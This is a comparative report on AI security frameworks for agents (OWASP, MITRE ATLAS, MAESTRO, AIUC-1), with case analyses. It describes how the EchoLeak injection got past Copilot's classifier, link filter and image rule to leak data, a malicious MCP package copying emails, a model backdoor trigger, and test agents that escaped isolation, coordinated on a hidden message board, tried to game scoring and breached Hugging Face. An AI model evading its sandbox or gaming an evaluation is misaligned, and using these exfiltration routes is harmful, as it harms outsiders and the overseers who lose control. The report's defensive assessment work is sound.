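The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on 1 September, is the largest of the tables. It maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, ISO standards and the EU AI Act. That makes 1,275 pairs of vulnerability and framework, each of which may involve several controls.

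*GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by Guilherme Junior, describes the project as it stood in April, when it had 41 vulnerabilities from three lists: ten from the LLM Top 10, ten from the Agentic Top 10 and 21 from OWASP's list of data security risks. The ten added by September probably come from OWASP's list for MCP. The April version had separate files for ATLAS, MAESTRO and AIUC-1, so it covered all four frameworks compared here. It used the 2025 edition of the LLM Top 10, so anyone who downloads a copy should check which edition its codes refer to.

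### Whether AIUC-1 has closed the gaps

AIUC's 15 July release was its first after OWASP's gap analysis. The table compares the release's text with the five themes in OWASP's summary. The verdicts are judgements about the controls, and AIUC may have meant some of those controls for purposes other than addressing these themes.

| Theme | What it would add for the shop | Related text in the July release | Verdict |
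|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Proof of which agent sent a request | Companies may give each agent a verifiable identity (A003) | Partly closed, because the control is optional |
| Runtime containment | A way to confine a misbehaving agent while it runs | Approved tools and transaction limits (D003); letting users stop the agent is optional (C009) | Partly closed |
| Architectural monitoring | A view of how agents, tools and data stores affect one another | Logs of the system's activity (E015) | Apparently open |
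| Supply-chain attestation | Signed evidence of where a model or tool came from | Authenticated connections to MCP servers (B008); optional checks for changes to approved tools (B006) | Partly closed |
| Schema controls | Strict rules for the form of each request to a tool | The optional B006 checks could reveal a changed tool description | Mostly open |

None of the five gaps seems fully closed. The two newest requirements, A008 on leaked passwords and B010 on flaws in code that an agent writes, address other problems. The release came only seven weeks after the crosswalk, so AIUC may have had little time to respond. The October release would be a fairer test of whether it accepts OWASP's criticism.

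How much each gap matters also depends on the buyer. Schema controls would not stop the planted ticket, because the agent's request for a refund on order 5512 is correctly formed. Runtime containment could limit the damage if the agent began to pay many such claims. If the shop added a second agent to check for fraud, agent identity would become more urgent, since a forged approval could then release money. The shop learns more from a supplier that can show how its agent handles these cases than from one that says AIUC-1 "has eight gaps" or "has closed the gaps".

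OWASP measured AIUC-1 against the Agentic Top 10, so its gap analysis cannot reveal risks that both omit, such as a weakness in the shop's process for changing email addresses.

### What a mapping shows

A link in a crosswalk shows that two entries cover related subjects. This saves an assessor time, especially when a customer asks about one framework and the evidence is filed under another. The link does not show that a control works or covers the whole risk.

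Suppose a crosswalk links ASI02 (Tool Misuse and Exploitation) to D003. The shop's supplier meets D003 by setting a refund limit of £900, and the auditor confirms that the limit works. The planted ticket then asks for a refund of £80, and the agent pays the attacker because the amount is under the limit. The link is correct and the control does what the supplier claims, but the risk remains because no rule requires the order to belong to the customer in the conversation.

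FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, openly acknowledges this limitation in mapping its controls for generative AI to Agent Threat Rules, a public set of rules for detecting attacks on agents. It calls the mapping "one-way and lossy" because the rules detect activity close to a control's purpose but are not equivalent to the control. An alarm for hidden instructions in a document is useful to the shop, but the agent still has permission to refund any order.

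Claims about AIUC-1 need the same caution. According to Resilient Cyber, the crosswalks on AIUC-1's website connect every requirement to existing standards while filling gaps where those standards don't mention agents. A requirement can do both only if a "mapping" is looser than equivalence. The crosswalks therefore don't show that a company certified under an older standard already meets AIUC-1, or the reverse.

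Crosswalks become more misleading when someone counts the links. Guilherme Junior describes a web application that gives users a coverage score in 60 seconds after they select the frameworks they say they implement. The application sensibly separates self-assessed scores from those backed by test results, but its highest grade requires test evidence for only about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, so a company could reach that grade with about half of them untested.

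The subject of the source list can also distort a count. The April version assigned 52% of the data security risks, presumably 11 of 21, to MAESTRO's Layer 2. That layer holds the data, so many risks from a data security list will naturally fall there, and the percentage is not evidence that most agents fail at Layer 2.

Even when a risk is mapped to tests, the meaning of a result can be unclear. In the April version, LLM01 appears under three stages of one red-teaming suite, with thresholds of 0% for reconnaissance, 5% for injection into the agent's logic and 10% for evasion. If these are the highest attack success rates allowed, as seems likely, the shop's agent could fail one stage and pass the others. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that listed only "LLM01 tested".

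People can also disagree about the links themselves. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends measuring agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction for chance matters because most pairs of entries, such as the 510 between the Agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, are unrelated. Suppose two people each examine the same 30 pairs and mark three as related, but choose completely different ones. They disagree on six pairs and agree that the other 24 are unrelated, so their raw agreement is 80% even though they agree on no links. Since each of them rejects 90% of the pairs, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = −0.11, slightly worse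 than chance.

The Alliance considers a sample of about 20 to 30 controls enough if it covers every category, including the rare ones. It warns that a language model producing a mapping may invent categories that look valid to a human reviewer. Software can catch these errors by checking each code against the official list, and would reject "ASI12". This check can't show whether a link between two real codes makes sense, which is why the Alliance treats the model as one rater among several. OWASP's descriptions of its crosswalks give no figure for agreement between mappers. An assessor who plans to rely on a particular link should read both entries.

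### The four frameworks side by side

| | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | MAESTRO | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System types | Language-model applications and agents; some guides cover other AI | Predictive, generative and agentic AI | Agent systems | Agents and agent systems |
| Stage of the lifecycle | Design, building and testing | Design, attack exercises and monitoring | Design, repeated after each change | A working product, before certification and every quarter after it |
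| Assumed attacker | Outsiders and insiders, but some entries need no attacker | Always an adversary | Mostly an adversary, though analysts can add accidents | Adversaries in security tests; none needed for errors or harmful output |
| Output | Ranked risks, test results and severity scores | Attack paths and matching mitigations | A threat model and a plan of repairs | An audit report and a certificate |
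| Update rhythm | LLM list: 2025 edition in November 2024, 2026 edition in August 2026; guides change separately | Monthly | First version in February 2025; draft of version 2 in June 2026 | Quarterly |
| Cost | Free to use, plus testers' time | Free to use, plus analysts' time | Free to use, plus analysts' time | Free to read; certification needs a yearly audit and quarterly tests |
| Publisher's independence | Non-profit; many contributors work for vendors | Non-profit; takes contributions from industry | Published by an industry non-profit | A company that also sells insurance |
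| Who judges the system | Anyone | Anyone | Usually the team that built it or its consultants | An accredited audit firm and AIUC |

An assessment can be biased even when the framework's publisher is independent. MITRE has no stake in whether the shop's agent passes, but the engineer who built the agent could use ATLAS and skip the most embarrassing attack path. AIUC has a financial interest in certification, but its process does involve people from outside the supplier. Bramwell reports that AIUC and the AICPA describe their joint offering as an independent review of business risk. It is fair to call the review independent of the supplier, but its independence from AIUC is more open to dispute.

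The free frameworks aren't necessarily cheaper to use. Building a thorough threat model and running 200 trials for each serious attack might cost the shop more than buying an already certified agent from a supplier. The shop would also learn more about its own configuration, which the supplier's auditor never saw.

The frameworks' different update schedules make them harder to combine. ATLAS and AIUC-1 together have about 16 scheduled releases a year, and OWASP revises its documents separately. A team that updated its mappings after every release would have little time for testing. It seems better to choose and record the versions at the start of an assessment, keep to them throughout, and check for new entries only at the next scheduled review.

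### Where the coverage differs most

ATLAS is the best choice when the system isn't built on a language model. Suppose the shop also runs a conventional model that scores each order for fraud, and a fraudster changes the delivery address, the basket and the time of purchase until the score falls below the threshold for review. ATLAS covers attacks that mislead predictive models, such as the 2020 exercise against Microsoft's resource-allocation model. The two OWASP lists are about language models and agents, so they give little help here, but OWASP's testing guide helps somewhat because it has tests for models in general. A MAESTRO analyst could include the fraud model if the support agent relies on its scores, and AIUC's auditor would examine it only if it fell within the agreed scope.

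AIUC-1 is weaker than the other frameworks at assessing attacks during training. OWASP has categories for poisoning and the supply chain, ATLAS has techniques for both, and MAESTRO's first two layers cover the model and its data. Most of the technical evidence for an AIUC-1 certificate comes from attacks on the finished agent, which can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone has trained into the model. If the model approved any refund whenever a message contained one particular string of eight random letters, there would be about 209 billion possible strings, and a tester who sent 2,000 different ones at random would have about a one in 100 million chance of finding it. Signed evidence of where the model came from and who could change it would be much more informative. OWASP's theme of supply-chain attestation is therefore one of its strongest criticisms of AIUC-1.

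OWASP and MAESTRO are the most useful for assessing failures that involve several agents. The Agentic Top 10 has separate categories for insecure messages between agents (ASI07) and for faults that spread (ASI08), and OWASP's multi-agent guide uses MAESTRO's layers to look for both. ATLAS can describe an attacker who moves from one agent to another, but not two agents that make each other's mistakes worse with no attacker involved. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 evaluates agent systems as well as individual agents, so an auditor could in principle examine the whole arrangement, though much depends on the scope of the audit. If the shop bought a certified support agent from one supplier and a certified fraud checker from another, both certificates could be sound even though nobody had tested whether the first agent could forge the second's approval.

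AIUC-1 covers more harms outside security than ATLAS or MAESTRO. Eighteen of its 51 requirements are in the Safety, Reliability and Society domains, although some of these, such as D003, also protect against attackers. For example, an agent that wrongly tells customers they have no right to return faulty shoes may cause the shop legal trouble without any security breach. AIUC-1 calls for tests of false and harmful outputs. OWASP would classify the error as Misinformation, and its testing guide also covers bias. An analyst using MAESTRO can include such failures, but only by thinking of them independently. ATLAS covers them only if an adversary causes them.

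The difference is greatest for organisational controls. AIUC-1 has 15 requirements under Accountability. *The standard for AI agent security, safety and reliability*, an AIUC-1 page promoting the standard in Latin America, summarises the domain as approval processes, plans for AI failures, checks on vendors and clear ownership. If the shop's agent starts paying false claims on a Sunday night, somebody needs the authority and the means to turn it off. A technical test can show that the off switch works, but not that anyone is on duty to use it. OWASP's verification standard and ATLAS's mitigations include some measures of this kind, and they can be analysed under MAESTRO's Layer 6, but none of the three involves examining the organisation as an auditor would.

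Sensiba finds that ISO 42001's controls overlap with AIUC-1's mainly in governance and data security. A supplier that pursues both certificates can reuse evidence from these areas, such as a policy on who approves a new model.

### Shared contributors and what agreement is worth

The same organisations, and in some cases the same people, helped develop several of the frameworks. Schellman says AIUC developed AIUC-1 with MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and the law firm Orrick, and that the standard puts ATLAS and OWASP's LLM Top 10 into practice. The Latin American page lists Christina Liaghati, who leads ATLAS at MITRE, and the OWASP GenAI Security Project as technical contributors. Ken Huang wrote MAESTRO and contributed to both OWASP lists. OWASP and AIUC jointly published version 0.8 of OWASP's scoring system.

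The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes MAESTRO, has added AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry, a public register of providers' security assessments, according to a press release of 30 June 2026 on its *Industry Leadership* page. The Alliance says the designation identifies providers that have demonstrated "safe, secure, and reliable AI agents". This claim is stronger than a certificate for one agent in one configuration can support. The listing helps buyers find certified suppliers and should make it easier to check that a certificate exists, but it appears to record AIUC's decision without adding a second examination.

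These connections are useful because people who have worked on ATLAS know which attacks researchers have demonstrated, and AIUC would waste effort by inventing its own list. Shared contributors also make it easier to keep terms consistent. However, the connections also make agreement between the frameworks much weaker evidence than it seems.

Agreement among the four frameworks is much stronger evidence that a risk matters if their publishers decided independently. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a newly described risk matters to agents like the shop's, and suppose each framework is three times as likely to include a risk that matters as one that doesn't. If all four publishers independently included the risk, the odds would be multiplied by 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81, giving 81 to 4, or about 95%. If three of them had copied the first, the odds would only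 be multiplied by 3, giving 3 to 4, or about 43%. The real frameworks lie somewhere between these extremes, since their contributors overlap but do not simply copy one another.

All four frameworks cover prompt injection, but much of that agreement comes from the same community of experts, so it can't settle whether OWASP's low incident count understates the danger. A successful attack on the shop's own agent would be better evidence that the shop has a problem than a fifth framework that lists prompt injection.

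OWASP contributed to AIUC-1 but still identified eight areas where the standard may fall short. These criticisms deserve attention because OWASP's ties to AIUC gave it some reason to be lenient. For the same reason, a buyer shouldn't take OWASP's silence on a subject as approval.

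## How the frameworks handle real incidents

The table assesses whether each framework would have led an assessor to the weakness beforehand, and then to a measure that would have stopped the harm. This is a harder test than finding a framework entry that fits a breach, which almost anyone can do once the details are public. The table covers three cases: EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found in January 2025; postmark-mcp, a malicious tool server of September 2025; and a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. The verdicts are judgements based on the frameworks' contents, not findings by their publishers. They are probably too generous, because it is hard to set aside knowledge of how an attack worked.

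| Framework | EchoLeak | postmark-mcp | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP lists | Weakness: yes. Measure: partly | Weakness: yes. Measure: probably | Weakness: partly. Measure: partly |
| ATLAS | Weakness: probably. Measure: partly | Weakness: probably. Measure: partly | Weakness: only if the assessor treats the agents as adversaries. Measure: partly |
| MAESTRO | (Weakness: probably. Measure: depends on the analyst) | Weakness: probably. Measure: depends on the analyst | Weakness: probably, if the team models the test environment. Measure: depends on the analyst |
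| AIUC-1 | (Weakness: possibly. Measure: unlikely) | (Weakness: partly. Measure: only through an optional control) | (Outside its usual scope) |

Verdicts in brackets rely on text released after the incident. Researchers found EchoLeak a month before MAESTRO was published, before AIUC launched, and eleven months before OWASP released its agent list. The AIUC-1 verdicts all use the 15 July 2026 release, so they show what the current standard might have done.

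### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could email an employee a message containing instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the message, collect internal data and put it in the web address of an image. The image then loaded automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, in May 2025, and it was publicly disclosed on 11 June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

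According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 (Critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (High). Both used CVSS version 3.1, and both scored the flaw as exploitable without special privileges or any action by the user.

The general weakness was foreseeable. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024. That attack also used an email to make Copilot collect data from the inbox and place it in a link, but the user had to click the link. The software developer Simon Willison called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical. This is true only in the sense that nobody had confirmed a real theft.

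An assessor in January 2025 could have used the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM Top 10, which ranked Prompt Injection first and Improper Output Handling fifth. Both entries cover the parts of Copilot that the attack used, but Microsoft had already put defences there. A classifier checked for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule limited where images could come from. The attack got past the classifier because its email read like an ordinary request to a colleague, past the filter because it used an alternative way of writing a link, and past the browser rule because the rule allowed a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch outside pages on request.

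An assessor who ticked off the two OWASP entries after confirming that the defences existed would therefore have missed the flaw. Finding it required attacking the whole chain and adapting after each failure, as Aim Security did. OWASP published its red-teaming guide that same month, but an assessor using only the list would have had no reason to doubt a filter that seemed to work.

ATLAS would help more today than it would have then. The July 2026 release includes a similar attack on Slack AI, in which a researcher planted a message in a public channel and the assistant later put a victim's secret key into a link. An assessor who found that case could try the same attack on Copilot. But MITRE added several of the relevant agent techniques only in autumn 2025, and the EchoLeak case (AML.CS0059) on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the disclosure. Even with monthly releases, ATLAS can lack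 recent cases, although MITRE published its OpenClaw investigation within days of the last attack.

A MAESTRO analyst would probably have traced the email from the outside world (Layer 7) into the retrieved data (Layer 2) and on to the model (Layer 1). It is harder to notice that data could leave through the image, because the image was part of the display, and few people think of a display as something that sends data. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so an analyst who listed only its tools might have concluded that stolen data had nowhere to go.

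AIUC-1's quarterly injection tests might have exposed the flaw if the testers had tried to steal data through the finished product. The classifier would probably have blocked a fixed set of hostile prompts, making the product appear secure. The requirement to limit an agent's access to data (A003) would not have helped much, because Copilot needs to read the employee's files to work.

Reddy and Gujral suggest that strict separation of trusted and untrusted text could have blocked the attack. One version they describe puts tags around outside content and tells the model not to obey anything between them, but the model can still ignore the tags. Two much stronger defenses would be to keep outside emails out of any request that also draws on internal files, and to prevent the display from contacting outside servers at all. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping the emails out makes Copilot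 less useful, which may explain why a company would prefer filters.

The paper also assigns at least one OWASP code to each of the attack's six steps, including Excessive Agency when Copilot retrieves the email and Overreliance for the instruction not to mention the email to the user. The codes come from the 2023 list, so they need converting for use with later editions. The mapping helps people discuss the attack, but it was made with hindsight, and a list broad enough to label every step afterwards may not have helped anyone anticipate any of them.

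Later attacks are a fairer test of foresight, because defenders already knew about EchoLeak. In these attacks, broad categories carried over from one product to the next better than individual repairs did. In Shadowleak, which researchers reported to OpenAI in June 2025, a hidden instruction in an email led ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's company might see no trace of it on its own network. A team would have missed this if it had learned only to fix the image links, but would have looked for it if it had learned that untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out are dangerous together. ChatGPT was later attacked by ZombieAgent, which MITRE dates to September 2025. A rule stopped ChatGPT from building its own web addresses, so ZombieAgent supplied a set of finished ones.

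### The malicious tool server

Postmark is a service that sends emails for companies. Its developers maintain an MCP server on GitHub that lets AI assistants use the service. Someone else copied the code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of software packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, the first fifteen versions did only what was advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, sent the package's publisher a blind copy of every email sent through it. The security company Koi reported this on 25 September.

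Counts of the victims vary. MITRE reports more than 1,000 downloads a week, the email company Paubox reports 1,643 downloads in total, and DCOD cites a figure of about 300 organisations. None of these figures reliably measures the harm, because a download doesn't show that anyone used the package, and one company may download it many times.

The attack needed no prompt injection, because the package added the extra recipient after the model had written the email and addressed it correctly. An agent could therefore pass every test of its resistance to hostile text while the package copied all its emails to the attacker.

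OWASP's 2025 list ranked Supply Chain third, so an assessor who followed it would have asked where the package came from. This was the best question to ask because the answer would have revealed the problem from the start. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* explains that Postmark maintained the official version elsewhere under the same name. Checking the publisher would have kept the package out even while its code was harmless. Inspecting the code of the fifteenth version would have found nothing wrong, and that result would no longer have been valid after the next update.

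Pinning the connector's version would also have worked. According to Paubox's description of the change, a team that stayed on the fifteenth version and compared each update with it before installing would have seen one added line. OWASP is rated "probably" for this measure because it is ordinary software practice and takes little effort, but the team might not have done it for a small email connector.

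The assessor also has to know that the connector exists. Idan Dardikman, Koi's co-founder, told ITPro that such servers don't appear in a company's software inventory and escape its supplier checks. A developer can install one in minutes without a purchase that would alert anyone. If the system description omits the connector, an assessment under any of the four frameworks will miss it, however good the framework's entries on supply chains are.

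ATLAS covers the attack route under AI Supply Chain Compromise, and MITRE added the case (AML.CS0053) on 31 March 2026, about six months after Koi's report. MITRE classes it as an "Incident" because it involved a real theft, whereas EchoLeak is classed as an "Exercise". An assessor using ATLAS in September 2025 would have learned that someone might tamper with a component, but not that its publisher might release fifteen harmless versions before a malicious one.

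MAESTRO's third layer includes tampered software libraries, so an analyst using it would probably have listed the threat. The layers also help show where to put a control. If the online shop limits who may receive customer data by checking each email before the agent passes it to the connector, the check will miss the malicious package's recipient, which is added afterward. The shop has to enforce the limit at the mail service instead, or compare the mail service's records with what the agent asked for. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) advised users to search those records for copies to the outside address, remove the package, and replace any credentials they had sent through it.

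Two of AIUC-1's current controls look relevant, but one would not have helped. Authenticating the connection to an MCP server (B008) confirms that the agent is talking to the server the company installed, but here the installed server was itself malicious. The optional check for changes to approved tools (B006) could have caught the update if it covered the tool's code as well as its description. The quarterly tests would most likely have missed the attack because only eight days passed between the malicious version and Koi's report. A test run once every 90 days has about a 9% chance of falling within a given eight-day period, and the testers would also have had to look for hidden recipients.

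### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability under reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past this isolation and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

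Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In a post of the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. This figure does not measure how many agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

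No outside attacker directed the agents. Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a benchmark, and quotes OpenAI's statement that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Greenblatt gives more weight to the agents' attempts to make the scoring system accept cheating. In both accounts, the agents harmed outsiders while trying to do well on a test that OpenAI had set.

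ATLAS fits this incident badly because it assumes an adversary. This hardly matters for Hugging Face, since a company defending its network can treat any intruder as an adversary, whatever its motive. OpenAI had the harder task of imagining its own models as the adversary. ATLAS does not rule this out, but an assessor would have to think of it unprompted. Many attack paths against agents also start with someone hijacking the agent. That did not happen here, so defences against prompt injection would have made no difference.

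None of the 15 newest case studies in the July release covers the intrusion. OpenAI didn't publish its technical report until 26 August, which may explain the omission. In a future case study, MITRE will have to fill in the actor field and classify the event as either an "Incident" or an "Exercise", although it began as an exercise and became an incident.

ASI10 (Rogue Agents) is the obvious label for the incident in the Agentic Top 10, and the message board raises problems close to ASI07, which covers communication between agents. It is less clear that ASI10 would have helped an assessor foresee the incident. An assessor who imagined a rogue agent as one with aims of its own might have dismissed the risk for agents that seemed absorbed in their assigned task. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which is fair if the goal was an honest result, but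 the agents' behaviour alone is equally consistent with taking the goal too seriously. ASI10 is more useful when the assessor asks what an agent could do if it pursued its task while ignoring every limit on how.

A layered model suits the incident better, provided the team applies it to the test environment. The team would then ask which components the supposedly separate agents shared, what each could reach from the infrastructure layer, and who was watching. Bishop Fox's advice to treat an agent as a possible insider threat would have led to similar questions. However, Huang's fifth layer treats evaluation mainly as a way to detect problems, and the July incident began inside an evaluation. An analyst could easily have counted the test environment as a defence and left it out of the analysis.

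*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), published eleven months earlier, had already identified a related gap. It lists threats to multi-agent systems that OWASP's guide does not cover, including hidden coordination between agents and harms that arise only when individually safe agents act together, and proposes adding them to MAESTRO. The paper anticipated this kind of threat, though not this particular system. An assessor who used only OWASP's guide would not have been warned about it.

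AIUC-1 certifies products, and a company would have no reason to submit an unreleased research model and its test environment. Several of AIUC-1's controls are still relevant, such as activity logging and tool restrictions. In the crosswalk of 25 May, about six weeks before the events began, OWASP listed runtime containment and architectural monitoring among the areas where AIUC-1 needed strengthening. Both are directly relevant to agents that leave their environment and coordinate unobserved.

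The strongest case for AIUC-1's approach is what happened before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* dates the behaviour to May and reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. A list of threats does little to help a company that doesn't act on evidence of a threat it already has. AIUC-1's audit of who responds to AI failures might have exposed this failure to respond, although an auditor might also have accepted a written plan as sufficient.

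In its technical report, OpenAI promises mostly familiar measures: tighter network access, confined execution, regular security testing, better alerts, monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and a central team for incidents. OpenAI also claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, an assessment of the product could have gone well but told the assessor little about the test environment, which lacked those guardrails.

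This matters to anyone who tests agents by attacking them or by loosening their limits. The shop's assessor ran the planted-ticket test on a copy of the agent with a dummy payment service. A test environment like this is also an agent system and needs its own threat model. Before such a test, someone should confirm that the copy has no live payment key and cannot email real customers or reach the courier's systems.

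### What coverage scores measure

Three famous incidents are too few to rank the frameworks. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), written in response to a request for information from NIST, attempts a broader comparison by scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The 16 include OWASP's Agentic Top 10 and ATLAS, but MAESTRO and AIUC-1 do not appear in the ranking.

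A language model produced about 1,700 candidate threats from a long technical description of agent systems, and a professional with an NVIDIA certificate in agentic AI reviewed them. The final list has nine categories. Nguyen and colleagues then gave each framework 1 for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. They counted scores of 2 or 3 as coverage.

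| Result | OWASP Agentic Top 10 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Threats covered (score 2 or 3) | 65.3%, or 126 | 52.8%, or 102 |
| Threats with a direct mitigation (score 3) | 14.5%, or 28 | 9.8%, or 19 |
| Categories where it had the highest average | Tools, identity, memory; joint first for injection | Trust between agents, workflow; joint first for injection |

OWASP's Agentic Top 10 had the highest coverage, at about two-thirds. A toolkit from the American defence department and a research framework called ATFAA-SHIELD tied for second at 62.2%. But most of the coverage is indirect. If only direct mitigations counted, OWASP's figure would fall to about one-seventh.

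The study contradicts itself in places. Its abstract states that no framework covers a majority of any category, but one framework covers 65.3% of all threats, so it must cover more than half of at least one category. The abstract may misstate a weaker result about averages across all 16 frameworks. According to the text, OWASP also leads in five categories, but the results table shows it leading in four, one of them shared.

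Several of the study's choices affect the ranking. Every threat counts equally, and the seven injection threats make up under 4% of the total, so perfect guidance on injection would raise a framework's score only slightly. Data leakage and non-determinism (behaviour that varies between runs) have 34 threats each. One of the five threats that no framework covers is a leftover category called "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which would be hard for any framework to address. The study cites the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which predates the agent techniques MITRE added that autumn, so the 52.8% probably understates the current catalogue's coverage.

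Nguyen and colleagues scored the frameworks themselves, and the expert review they describe checked the threats but not the scores. A threat counts as covered if the guidance on it is rated at least "moderate" (2) rather than "minimal" (1). If a second scorer lowered 24 of OWASP's scores from 2 to 1, its coverage would drop to 52.8%, level with ATLAS. The ranking is reasonable evidence that OWASP's agent list discusses more of these threats than most general guidance does, but small differences between frameworks mean little.

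Even a perfect score would mean only that a framework's document mentions every threat. EchoLeak succeeded even though OWASP had listed the categories it exploited and Microsoft had built defences at those points. To stop a threat that the framework mentions, the assessor has to recognise it in the system, the team has to build a control, and the control has to work. Suppose a framework mentions 65% of the threats and each step succeeds 80% of the time. The team would then stop about a third of the threats, since 0.65 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

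A control can also block more threats than a framework lists. For example, a shop's rule that refunds may go only to the customer in the conversation blocks refunds to strangers, whether an old ticket, a courier message or a source on no list prompted them. A coverage study would count only the threats that the framework links to that rule.

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* tracked whether attackers later breached assessed systems, so their results don't show whether using any of the four frameworks reduces breaches. OWASP's record of incidents can't show this either, because it doesn't include the number of assessed systems that had no incident.

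A convincing study would have to follow similar agents with and without an assessment and count breaches in the same way for both. Companies that pay for a certificate are probably already more careful, so a simple comparison would make the framework look more effective than it is. If 5% of unassessed agents suffered a serious breach each year and an assessment halved that rate, researchers would need about 900 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Companies would also have to notice their breaches and report them.

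## How to choose among the frameworks, with one system assessed from start to finish

Nobody has shown that one of the four frameworks prevents more breaches than another, so the choice depends on what each produces and what the assessor needs. The answers to six questions largely determine that choice. The questions are in order because an early answer can make a later question irrelevant. For example, a team that only wants a repair list for its own engineers doesn't need a certificate, even if it can afford one.

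### Six questions in order

1. What decision will the assessment support? A team that is still designing a system needs a threat model, so it should start with MAESTRO. A decision to launch needs test results and a pass mark, and OWASP's guides help with the tests. A decision to buy needs evidence from the supplier, which AIUC-1 is designed to provide. If nobody can name a result that would change the decision, the team should probably postpone the assessment.

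2. Does the system act or only answer? OWASP's LLM Top 10 is enough for a system that only answers, but one that acts needs the Agentic Top 10 as well. If the system contains no language model, the assessor should go to ATLAS.

3. Is it one agent or several? A shortened MAESTRO analysis usually suffices for one. Several agents call for all seven layers and OWASP's multi-agent guide. STRIDE is enough for a system with no tools, memory or autonomy.

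4. What access does the assessor have? With the code, the settings and a test copy, an assessor can trace threats through the layers, check controls and attack the system. With only a chat window, the assessor can try ATLAS techniques but often can't tell why an attack failed. The model may have refused, or a fixed rule may have blocked the action, and the fixed rule is more likely to survive the next model update.

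5. Who must trust the result? A company's own engineers can accept an internal assessment. Outsiders will want someone independent, though not necessarily a certificate. AIUC recommends that banks use qualified outside assessors when they lack the competence, independence or access to evidence.

6. What time and money are available? Sigman estimates that most organisations need four to eight weeks for an AIUC-1 assessment. Heng (2025), in *Comparing AI Security Frameworks*, written for the security vendor Straiker, rates OWASP as the most developer-friendly of the frameworks it covers and MAESTRO as complex to put into practice. This question comes last because a shortage of time should narrow the scope of an assessment without changing its purpose. A team that asks it first may choose a checklist simply because it is quick.

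### Five short cases

An image classifier that spots damaged parcels on a conveyor belt has no prompts or tools, so ATLAS is the only one of the four worth much time. The assessor would look for ways to fool the camera or corrupt the training images. Dust and poor light will probably cause more failures than attacks, but ATLAS doesn't cover them because they involve no adversary. *Advai*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes a toolkit that tests vision models with camera noise, changed lighting and rotation as well as deliberate attacks. The owner has to add tests like these and decide how much accuracy the classifier may lose.

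To assess an internal RAG chatbot for staff, the assessor should use the 2026 LLM Top 10 and MAESTRO's Layer 2, which covers the chatbot's documents. The main danger is that the chatbot gives a junior employee information meant only for directors. The assessor also needs the company's own rules on who may read what, which none of the four frameworks can supply. The assessor could request the same 20 restricted facts under each of ten staff roles and compare the answers with those rules. The assessor should also check whether the chat window loads outside images, because EchoLeak used image loading to take data from an assistant that could not send emails.

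A coding agent reads repositories and runs commands, so assessing one requires both OWASP lists, especially ASI04 (supply chain) and ASI05 (unexpected code execution). ATLAS helps trace a path from a poisoned file to the developer's credentials. Leath and Huang scanned dozens of codebases and report that every agent with access to tools had critical findings, so a critical rating can't help a company choose between two such agents. Their scanner may be more useful for blocking code changes that introduce a new critical threat. The company still needs code review and automated tests, because none of the frameworks establishes whether the code the agent writes does what the developer wanted.

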